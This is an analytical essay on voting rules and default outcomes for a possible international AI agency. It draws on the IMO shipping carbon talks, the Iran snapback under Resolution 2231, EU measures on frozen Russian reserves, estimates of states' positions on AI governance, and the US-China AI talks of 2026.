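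The chair of the greenhouse gas talks then wrote a compromise, and the committee approved it as a basis for further negotiation. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The chair replaced the two levels of emission limits with a single one that would split in two at a later, unspecified date. Shipping companies could also invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the second change. Tonga objected that the text only postponed the main disputes. The next talks are in April and October 2027, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), so the rules can now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, instead of 2027.

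The chair moved the text toward the opponents because they could deny it a two-thirds majority, which is how a blocking minority usually influences a draft. The United States helped form that minority, but its allies had their own reasons. *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (cash.ch, 2026) reports that Lukas Leppert, who followed the December talks for a German conservation group, named Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia among the other opponents. Panama and Liberia could also contribute much of the tonnage needed for a formal objection if the committee adopted the framework.

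Tacit acceptance speeds up changes that most governments support or ignore, but it does little for a change that a third of them oppose. It also gives opponents more reason to fight a rule's adoption, because they can no longer stop it by failing to ratify it. An AI agency should therefore settle the procedure before any dispute begins. Its charter could list the technical annexes that members revise by tacit acceptance, and require the approval of two thirds of members, including the United States and China, to add or remove an item. Each of those two states could then veto changes to the list and still opt out of a particular update. Opting out would disadvantage a state only if other members applied the update in their own markets, as ports apply shipping rules to visiting ships.

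## Sanctions on Iran and Russia: what happens when no agreement is reached

Tacit acceptance speeds up revision by changing the default. Defaults matter even more where members hold vetoes, because a veto can only block a decision, which leaves the default in place. Any veto holder can therefore end a restriction that lapses unless members agree to renew it, or keep one that stands until they agree to lift it.

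Two recent Russian vetoes in the Security Council had different effects because only one of the two sets of sanctions had an end date. UN sanctions on people accused of obstructing peace in Mali ended in August 2023, when Russia vetoed a renewal that 13 of the 15 members supported. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date and remain in force, because lifting them would need the consent of the United States, France and the United Kingdom. The panel of experts that monitored them did have an end date, and a Russian veto ended its monitoring in March 2024, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

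### How Resolution 2231 reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Council had imposed its sanctions through six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, and it had to pass another to end them. Western governments worried that Russia or China could then veto new sanctions if Iran broke the agreement.

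*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) describes the solution in Resolution 2231, which ended the old sanctions on Iran once UN inspectors had verified its first steps. Any state in the agreement could still notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". If the Council did not then adopt a new resolution continuing the relief within thirty days, the old sanctions returned, a mechanism diplomats called the snapback. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that new resolution, but a Russian or Chinese veto could not stop them from returning. Resolution 2231 also fixed the question the Council would vote on, which left little for an agenda setter to choose.

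Galbraith writes that any one state in the agreement could in effect end the sanctions relief, though this is not quite true of Germany, which has no veto. A German complaint would have restored the sanctions only if a permanent member vetoed a resolution to continue the relief or fewer than nine members voted for it.

An example with invented numbers shows why both sides could accept this design. Suppose the agreement lasts two years. Iran loses 5 at the start by dismantling equipment and gains 4 a year from sanctions relief. A Western government gains 1 in each year that Iran complies and loses 3 if Iran cheats in the second year while the relief continues. The government puts the chance of cheating at p.

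If a Russian veto can keep the relief in place, the Western government expects 1 + (1 − p) × 1 − 3p = 2 − 4p, so it signs only if p is below one half. If the relief lapses after a year unless everyone renews it, the Western government is safe, but it can demand concessions in exchange for renewing. Iran then signs only if it expects to lose less than 3 of the 4 points that the second year is worth. Under a snapback, the Western government can end the relief if Iran cheats, so it expects 2 − p, which is always positive. Iran gains 3 if it complies. Both sign, as long as complaints follow real violations.

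Iran's sanctions relief proved less secure in practice. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and no UN resolution prevented it from doing so. Iran began exceeding the agreed limits in 2019. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, most Council members replied that it was no longer part of the agreement.

### The votes of 2025

The power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, after which the relief would become permanent. France, Germany and the United Kingdom therefore could not wait for a better moment. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. On 28 August they notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the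 required draft on 8 September, according to Security Council Report (2025).

The table shows the votes that followed.

| Date | Question | For, against, abstaining | Could a veto stop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the relief | 4, 9, 2 | Yes | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 for six months | 4, 9, 2 | Yes | Failed |
| 12 March 2026 | Adopt an agenda covering the Iran sanctions committee | 11, 2, 2 | No | Passed |
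| 17 September 2026 | Renew the panel of experts for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Yes | Failed |
| 27 October 2026 | Adopt the agenda for a meeting on Iran | 11, 2, 2 | No | Passed |

Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for either draft resolution in September 2025, so the Western members did not need to use their vetoes. According to the UN Secretariat, the old sanctions on Iran applied again from 27 September.

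Russia, China and Iran dispute this. Russia argued that the three European governments had not first used the agreement's own procedure for settling disputes, and Iran's UN mission makes the same accusation. The British representative replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notification, according to the UN record of the 19 September meeting. According to Galbraith, the dispute procedure adds up to 35 days to the Council's 30. Starting it on 28 August could therefore have delayed the return of sanctions until about 1 November, after the power to restore them had expired. The three governments had already invoked the procedure once, in January 2020, without a result.

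China also argued that the crisis began with the American withdrawal. This is a reasonable point about fairness, but Resolution 2231 did not make one party's right to complain depend on another's conduct. There was also little doubt that Iran had exceeded the agreement's limits. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had reported more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

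Galbraith noted in 2015 that if a complaint was plainly not made in good faith, other states could treat the relief as still in force and decline to apply the old sanctions. Russia and China have done this on procedural grounds. After the vote on 26 September, the Russian representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", the UN reported. On 2 December 2026, Iran still maintained that the resolution had ended in October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

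### How far the restored sanctions apply

The default restored the text of the sanctions, but much of the work of applying them required new decisions, which Russia and China could block. The sanctions came back with a committee of Council members that decides by consensus. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) found that the committee held no meetings in its first nine months. Russia and China apparently blocked an American update to the list of sanctioned people and firms, the appointment of eight experts, and the committee's report on its own activities. The committee received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none.

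The committee also has no chair. The dispute prevented the Council from agreeing on chairs for its other subsidiary bodies, and by August 2026 the deadlock had lasted a record eight months. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organization, told The National that Russia was retaliating for the snapback (*Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock*, 2026). A state that loses its veto on one question can thus block decisions on others, by veto or by withholding consensus.

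The Council can still discuss Iran, because procedural votes are not subject to a veto. Eleven members outvoted Russia and China on the agenda in March, but the two countries' veto defeated the same 11 on the expert panel in September. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the committee has no fixed term but the panel does. The veto ended the panel, whose members the Council had never approved, and left the committee and the sanctions in place. The United States now wants an independent multinational panel to report on compliance, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). A group of governments set up a similar team for North Korea after the 2024 veto.

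It is hard to tell whether the sanctions are working. The EU and the United Kingdom apply them, but Russia and China do not consider themselves bound by them. The American broadcaster VOA reported a US ambassador's claim that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the sanctions, but no UN experts are in place to check it. In October the IAEA's director general said that Iran was still withholding access to all its declared nuclear material except at the Bushehr power plant, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 and the war that began in February 2026 are at least as likely as the sanctions to explain Iran's behavior.

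### The EU changes the default on Russian assets

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia, which date from 2014, lapse unless every government agrees to renew them, normally every six months. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU also banned transactions with Russia's central bank. The ban immobilized about 210 billion euros of the bank's reserves, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian firm that holds securities for investors. Until December 2025, any one government could have freed this money by refusing a renewal.

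Each renewal date gave every government a chance to demand concessions in exchange for its agreement. In March 2025, for example, several people came off a related sanctions list before Hungary agreed to an extension. The renewal dates also made the frozen reserves less useful. In 2024 the G7 group of rich democracies planned to lend Ukraine 50 billion dollars and repay the loan from the profits on those reserves. The United States wanted assurance that the reserves would stay frozen, and the European Commission proposed renewing the freeze every three years. Changing the interval required unanimity too, and Hungary would not agree.

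On 12 December 2025 the governments adopted a separate regulation under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. Only Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. The regulation prohibits returning the assets to the Russian central bank, with no six-month limit. Broadly, the ban lasts until Russia has ended the war and paid for the damage, and returning the money would no longer threaten the EU's economy. The timing mattered because an American peace plan published in November had proposed spending part of the money.

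The regulation left a single government with almost no leverage over the immobilization. Hungary and Slovakia together have about 3 percent of the EU's population, far too little to form a blocking minority. A blocking minority can now keep the assets frozen, whereas previously one government could have released them. The Commission has also gained power, because the Council would normally need a Commission proposal to repeal the regulation.

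The objection to the change is that it used an economic emergency clause to decide a foreign policy question, for which the treaties require unanimity. The governments that supported it argued that returning the money would help Russia continue the war and so harm Europe's economy. This is plausible, but many foreign policy decisions have economic effects, and the same reasoning could remove other vetoes. Like Russia and China in the Iran dispute, Hungary lost a power to block and then challenged the legality of the procedure. But the EU has a court that can decide such a challenge, and most of the reserves are in one firm that must obey EU law, whereas the sanctions on Iran need the cooperation of every state that trades with it.

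The regulation settled only whether Russia's reserves stay frozen. A week later EU leaders considered lending them to Ukraine but could not agree, largely because Belgium feared having to repay Russia if the plan failed in court. They decided to borrow 90 billion euros instead. The other economic sanctions on Russia still lapse unless they are renewed unanimously, so a government that has lost its leverage over the reserves may ask for more concessions when those sanctions come up for renewal.

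### Which default is better

The table compares the four arrangements after a disagreement.

| Restriction | If members cannot agree | Who can end it | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali sanctions, most EU sanctions on Russia | It lapses | Any veto holder | Only all veto holders together |
| North Korea sanctions | It stays | Only all veto holders together | Any veto holder |
| Iran sanctions after a complaint under Resolution 2231 | It returns | Nine Council members, if no permanent member vetoes | Any permanent member |
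| Russian reserves since December 2025 | It stays | A qualified majority, on a Commission proposal | A blocking minority or the Commission |

A restriction that stays in force until members agree to end it survives a change of government or a bargain between one member and the target, but it can also last too long. Galbraith uses the legal scholar David Caron's term "reverse veto" for the power to stop the Council from ending a measure. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States used this power to prevent the Council from easing its sanctions on Iraq. It later cited Council resolutions from that period as a legal basis for invading Iraq in 2003, an interpretation that many states rejected. Governments that expect a restriction to be used this way may refuse to impose it at all.

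When a restriction expires unless renewed, members must justify it again to keep it, and ending it does not require persuading its strongest supporter. But the member least concerned about expiry gains the most from each renewal, as with the Security Council's missions. Obstruction does not always end in expiry. EU governments had renewed the economic sanctions on Russia more than twenty times by the end of 2025, and a holdout usually did better by accepting a concession than by letting the sanctions lapse. The greater harm may come before any deadline, when others cannot rely on a rule that might end within months, as with the G7 loan.

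Caron proposed in 1993 that a large majority of the Council should be able to end a resolution, with no permanent member having a veto. The EU's regulation on Russian reserves comes close to this, because no single state controls either outcome. Galbraith thinks a complaint procedure such as the snapback is fairer than a reverse veto, because the state that wants to end a measure has to give a reason and wait. The dispute over Iran supports a stricter version, in which an independent body, such as the IAEA, must confirm the violation before the default changes. Russia and China would still have objected to some points, but they would have had fewer grounds for dispute.

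### Whether states would join

The Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously (UN, 2015), so veto holders will sometimes agree to a default that they cannot later protect with a veto. But Russia and China gave up a veto only over measures against Iran, and only for ten years. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would accept restrictions on themselves. Either might insist on an expiry date, because it would otherwise need its rival's consent to lift the limits on its own research. The rival would then hesitate to give up anything permanent, such as a lead in computing power, in return for a limit that might lapse at the next renewal.

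The two states might accept a long initial term that would end early only if inspectors found that the other had broken the limit. The Iran case also suggests that the inspection body's term and budget, and the power to appoint inspectors, should continue by default for as long as the limit does. Otherwise either state could leave the limit in force and veto the means of checking it. Russia's position has since hardened. Its ambassador said in September 2026 that Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Another snapback clause would therefore probably be much harder to negotiate.

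## How far apart states are on AI governance

A default such as the snapback only matters once governments have agreed on a rule for it to protect, and whether they can agree depends on how far apart their ideal points are. Political scientists estimate those points from votes, speeches and documents, but governments also use these to bargain and to impress others. There is little evidence on AI, and the ranking of states changes with the question.

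### Ideal points from UN votes

The most widely used estimates of states' preferences come from votes in the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote and resolutions on most subjects are not binding. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) estimates states' ideal points from 1946 to 2012 on a single dimension, which reflects their attitude to the US-led liberal order.

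Models of this kind start from Tsebelis's assumption that an actor prefers the nearer of two policies. On one issue, the expression g(c) from the proof of absorption simplifies to

g(c) = 2(x − s)(c − m), with m = (x + s)/2.

Here s is the status quo, x is the proposal and m is the midpoint between them. A state on the proposal's side of the midpoint supports the proposal, and a state on the other side opposes it. One vote therefore shows which side of the midpoint a state is on, but not how far it is from the midpoint. Many votes with different midpoints narrow down its position.

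Real votes also contain accidents, so the model adds chance. For state i, year t and resolution v, it sets

Z = β × θ + ε,

where θ is the state's ideal point that year, β measures how sharply the resolution separates states, and ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The state votes yes if Z is below a lower cutoff, no if it is above an upper cutoff, and abstains in between. Each resolution has its own β and its own cutoffs, which the model estimates together with the ideal points.

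Suppose β is 1.5 and the cutoffs are 1 and 2. A state at 0 then has an 84 percent chance of voting yes, a 14 percent chance of abstaining and a 2 percent chance of voting no. For a state at 2, the chances of yes and no are reversed, so this vote separates the two states well. If the cutoffs were 5 and 6, the state at 0 would almost always vote yes, and the state at 2 would do so 98 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore learn very little from a popular resolution about the states that support it.

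A state's position can also seem to change when only the agenda has changed. Bailey and his co-authors deal with this by using the content of resolutions. The Assembly passes many nearly identical texts year after year, and these serve as fixed points for comparison. The model also assumes that a state's position in one year is a good guide to its position in the next.

The method has other assumptions that are easier to doubt. It treats votes as sincere, although some governments vote with a regional bloc or in return for favors. Gallop and Minhas object in *A network approach to measuring state preferences* that ideal points leave out patterns in the wider network of relations among states. Different versions of the estimates agree closely, with correlations of about 0.98 according to the dataset description reposted by Researchclopedia. This shows that the estimates are stable, but not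 that they measure what states want on a particular subject.

On this general dimension, the United States is near one end and China is well toward the other, among many developing countries. If states were divided the same way on AI governance, an agency in which both countries held vetoes could change very little.

### Why the general dimension may misplace states on AI

The Federal Reserve's *Fragmentation?* (2025) lists a measure of geopolitical distance derived from these ideal points, on which countries friendly to the United States tend to score higher. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates scored −0.84, close to Afghanistan's −0.74 and far from Australia's 0.30. In 2026 the Australian and Emirati governments both endorsed an appeal for mandatory testing of advanced AI models.

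The measure can also move without any obvious change in what a government wants. Austria's score went from −0.31 in 2021 to 0.14 in 2023 while the same two parties governed. Votes on the war in Ukraine may explain much of this, or the United States and China may have moved, and neither explanation has much to do with AI.

*A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) adds a second dimension to the analysis of Assembly votes. Because this dimension is drawn from the whole agenda, it also mostly reflects the subjects the Assembly votes on most often, such as disarmament, human rights, development and the Middle East. AI has produced too few contested votes to shape either dimension.

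### AI resolutions and the vote on the UN panel

The UN General Assembly adopted its first AI resolutions without a vote. The United States sponsored one in March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI, and China sponsored another that July on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each country supported the other's text. The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2024) covers only resolutions adopted by recorded vote, so it omits both. Their adoption without a vote shows that every government could accept the texts, but this may have been because governments agreed or because the texts required little of them.

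Consensus in the General Assembly can hide disagreement, as it did over the Assembly's scientific panel on AI. Members agreed to create the panel in August 2025 without a vote. When they voted on its 40 members in February 2026, the result was 117 to 2, AP reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor.

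The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. The panel sets no limits on anyone, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies when it presented its first report in July. The American objection was therefore about who should have a say over AI, and the vote is almost no evidence of how strict the United States thinks safety rules should be.

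The vote also overstates the agreement among the other states. It shows 117 states on the same side of one midpoint, but they could be anywhere on that side. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian expert on the panel, so its abstention doesn't indicate its view of AI. Another 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Some may have been absent by choice, and others may have lost their vote because they owed the UN money.

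States divide differently in votes on military AI. In December 2023 the Assembly voted by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. The United States, France and the United Kingdom voted in favor, China abstained, and India and Russia voted against. Two years later the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. China voted with Russia on the scientific panel but not on autonomous weapons in 2023, so even the two of them do not form a fixed bloc on AI.

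### Who signs declarations, and who doesn't

Governments can choose whether to sign the declarations from international summits, and the lists of signatories vary more than the votes. Hirdaramani's *The UK's AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI* reports that 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed. At the next major summit with a contested text, in Paris in February 2025, China signed but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

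In February 2026, the month of the UN panel vote, the United States and China both endorsed a general, voluntary declaration at a summit in New Delhi, but neither endorsed the declaration of a military AI summit in Spain. In 2023 both had endorsed its predecessor in The Hague, and in 2024 the United States endorsed a similar text in Seoul but China did not. Whether a government signs depends heavily on the wording, the host and the timing, so the number of declarations it has signed is a poor measure of its position.

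The most informative recent text is the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched at the UN on 21 September. It has three demands. Companies should accept mandatory testing, with independent evaluators, before they release a model. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

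Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed it at the launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Russia, India, France or the United Kingdom. Only eight of the EU's 27 members were on the list, so the Commission's endorsement did not represent every EU government.

A refusal to support the Call is hard to interpret because a government might reject the mandatory testing, the new institution or both. The American vote on the scientific panel suggests that the institution alone would have been enough to deter the United States. China supports international bodies on AI, so it may have objected instead to outside evaluators or to a text it had no part in writing.

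A missing signature can reveal little about a state's position. France did not sign the September appeal, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warned at the time against treating its absence as opposition. Seven weeks later, President Macron gathered governments and companies for an online meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). That text cites the September appeal as part of its groundwork and commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models.

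According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed along with France, and those five had already endorsed the Call for Control. France therefore probably did not object to independent evaluation in September. It may have disliked the idea of a new institution, or preferred to lead its own initiative.

Prime Ministers Andy Burnham of the United Kingdom and Sanae Takaichi of Japan took part in the Paris meeting, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but their governments were not among the signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Takaichi supported technical exchanges on risk but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Burnham wanted to advance international standards during the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027. Both prime ministers seem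 to want governments to coordinate their rules without handing decisions to a common body.

### Estimating positions from documents

Speeches and policy papers could fill the gaps that votes leave. Bailey, Lee and Voeten, in *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches*, turned to speeches because the Council has few contested votes, which is also the problem with AI. A widely used method called Wordfish estimates positions from word counts. It assumes that the expected number of times government i uses word j is

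exp(a + b + w × p),

where a allows for the length of the document, b for how common the word is, p is the government's position and w is the weight of the word. Suppose "mandatory" has a weight of 1, "innovation" has a weight of −1, and both are equally common. A government at position 1 would use "mandatory" about seven times as often as "innovation", and a government at −1 would do the reverse.

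Word counts can show how far apart governments are when opposing sides use different words, but diplomatic texts on AI tend not to show such differences. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, read documents that governments had agreed on in the UN, the OECD, the G7, NATO and other forums. He repeatedly found the claims that AI begins a new era, that its spread is inevitable, and that it brings both opportunities and risks. A word count would place most of these documents close together, however much the governments behind them disagree. The study is a close reading of texts up to mid-2025 and does not assign positions to individual states.

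Documents that governments write alone should reveal more about their positions than documents they write together. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that many governments care more about getting the technology than about restricting it, though it doesn't show where any one state stands.

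A researcher who scaled these submissions would have to validate the result. A useful scale should place the United States and Paraguay apart from other states on the UN's powers, because they voted differently. It should also give similar results when a second reader codes the documents by hand, and when the researcher leaves out translated texts. Even then, a scale built from one set of documents would probably mix safety, authority and access, which governments do not trade off in the same way.

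### Strictness, authority and access

States' disagreements are easier to compare as three questions: how strict safety limits on AI should be, whether governments should decide alone or through an international body, and how freely advanced chips and models should cross borders.

The United States relies mostly on voluntary safety limits. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The EU has a binding AI Act but has delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. China has binding rules for AI services offered to the public, though these deal mostly with content.

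The United States has the strongest position to protect on access to AI. The UN panel found that the country has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. In 2026 the American government used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended the models entirely for several weeks to comply. In *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026), the industry group European AI Forum demanded an emergency summit on Europe's technological independence, though European governments may not have shared its view.

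According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), medium-sized economies can therefore either adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, or limit adoption and risk falling behind. The memo proposes that these economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build advanced models of their own.

Both great powers also offer access to friendly countries. Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian opinion article, notes that India has joined Pax Silica but not WAICO or the Call for Control. It adds that India has long argued that AI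 rules must not freeze the gap between those with the technology and those without it.

Each position in the table has a score from 0 to 4. A higher score means stricter limits, more power for international bodies, or freer access. The scores are rough judgments, and another reader could reasonably change most of them by a point.

| | Strictness of safety limits | Who decides | Access to chips and models |
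|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1: voluntary testing | 1: national rules, coordinated with like-minded states | 1: exports to partners, with tight controls |
| China | 2: binding rules, largely on content | 3: UN bodies and its own new organization | 3: opposes American export controls |
| EU | 3: binding law, partly delayed | 4: Commission backs exploring an institution that can verify | 2: dependent on American suppliers, and a partner in Pax Silica |
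| United Kingdom | 1: voluntary testing by a state institute | 2: common standards | 2: dependent on American suppliers |
| France | 3: bound by EU law | 2: common framework for evaluation | 2: dependent, but has a developer of its own, Mistral |
| Russia | 1: few binding rules | 2: UN bodies, preferably where it can block | 3: wants Western export controls lifted |
| India | 1: guidelines, no general AI law | 2: intergovernmental forums | 3: wants wider access |

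The distance between the United States and each of the others follows by subtraction.

| Distance from the United States | Strictness | Who decides | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| EU | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The EU is further from the United States than China is on safety limits and on who decides. On access, China, Russia and India are the furthest from the United States, and the EU is closer. Russia and the United Kingdom are equally close to the United States on strictness, although they are at opposite ends in UN votes on foreign policy.

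The overall ranking depends on how much each question matters. If all three count equally, the United States is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 from China and √(4 + 9 + 1), or about 3.7, from the EU. China is closer unless access counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as each of the other questions. That weight is plausible for the United States, which treats China's access to advanced chips as a matter of national security. These scores are too coarse to settle the ranking, but they show that two states' general rivalry is a poor guide to how far apart they are on a particular rule.

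The positions also suggest where two veto holders could agree. No international limit on AI development exists, so the status quo on strictness is close to 0. The United States at 1 would accept any limit below 2, and China at 2 would accept any limit below 4, so the winset lies between 0 and 2. On access, the status quo is close to the American ideal point because the United States largely controls the supply. It is also close on who decides, because international bodies on AI can currently do little more than report and convene. The United States would therefore refuse any change that China wants on either issue.

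Even the modest agreement on safety may therefore be out of reach. Each state would want proof that the other was obeying a limit, and an international body is the obvious way to provide it, but the United States objects to such a body more than to the limit itself. The EU wants stricter limits than either of them, so if it had a veto, it could block agreements that both would accept.

### How far to trust stated positions

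A government can take a position because it expects to gain by doing so. China risks little by supporting UN bodies while American opposition makes them unlikely to gain real powers, and its position might change if one asked to inspect Chinese laboratories. The Tribune's article describes Beijing as content to hold the rhetorical high ground "while conceding nothing on capability". The United States has the opposite incentive, because if it expects other states to want its participation badly, it can refuse at first and wait for a better offer.

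The signatories also gave up little by signing the Call for Control. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and sets no threshold. Most signatory governments have no company building the most advanced models, so mandatory testing would fall mainly on American and Chinese firms. Some of these governments might hesitate if the rules applied to a project like the one in the Uppsala memo.

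Positions also change with governments. The United States signed the Bletchley declaration under President Biden and refused to sign the Paris declaration under President Trump, whose White House has since rejected global control of AI. The United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit under one prime minister, declined to sign in Paris under another, and now wants to promote international standards under a third. These changes happened within about three years, faster than most international organizations amend their charters. Negotiators who choose a voting rule based on how far apart two governments are will be giving vetoes to later governments whose positions they cannot measure.

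## United States–China talks on AI in 2026 and the room for a package deal

The United States and China bargained directly over AI in 2026, and governments usually reveal more about their preferences in bargaining than in speeches. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After each meeting, the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed about AI, and neither published a rule that anyone could check.

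### Three summits

The two countries agreed to start an official AI dialogue in November 2023 and held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The subject came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and rare earths, but not AI. China gave its account two days later, when a foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda.

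Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi urged safeguards at the summit that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so Trump's description of China's position was at best incomplete.

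The White House then announced two results, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). One was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) The other was a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Until the governments settle this, each can veto any warning by deciding that an event was not an incident.

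The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. China's account mentions neither guardrails nor military AI.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have AI guardrails, at least at a minimum level, but that they had not gone into definitions, according to Reuters. The next day he told reporters that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails". *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ, found no details of the guardrails' content, timing or application. On Trump's account, which China has not confirmed, the leaders agreed that there should be guardrails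 but not on any particular one. Some outlets, including BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", which is a stronger claim than the wire reports support.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) takes from Reuters. He said that the leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. These rules are very different, because the second would let a drone choose a target by itself once a person had ordered the operation, and the first would not.

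VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The American military has similar ambitions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Both governments therefore have reason to prefer the narrower rule, or to leave the wording vague.

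The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The leaders have also left tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce for Miami, so AI will have to compete for their attention. The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Whether a veto would bring the United States in

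A White House official told the Security Council in September that the United States "totally rejects" a global scheme of control over AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). These statements could mean that the United States would refuse to join any agency, or only one it cannot block. If it would refuse any agency, offering a veto would slow the agency down without bringing the United States in.

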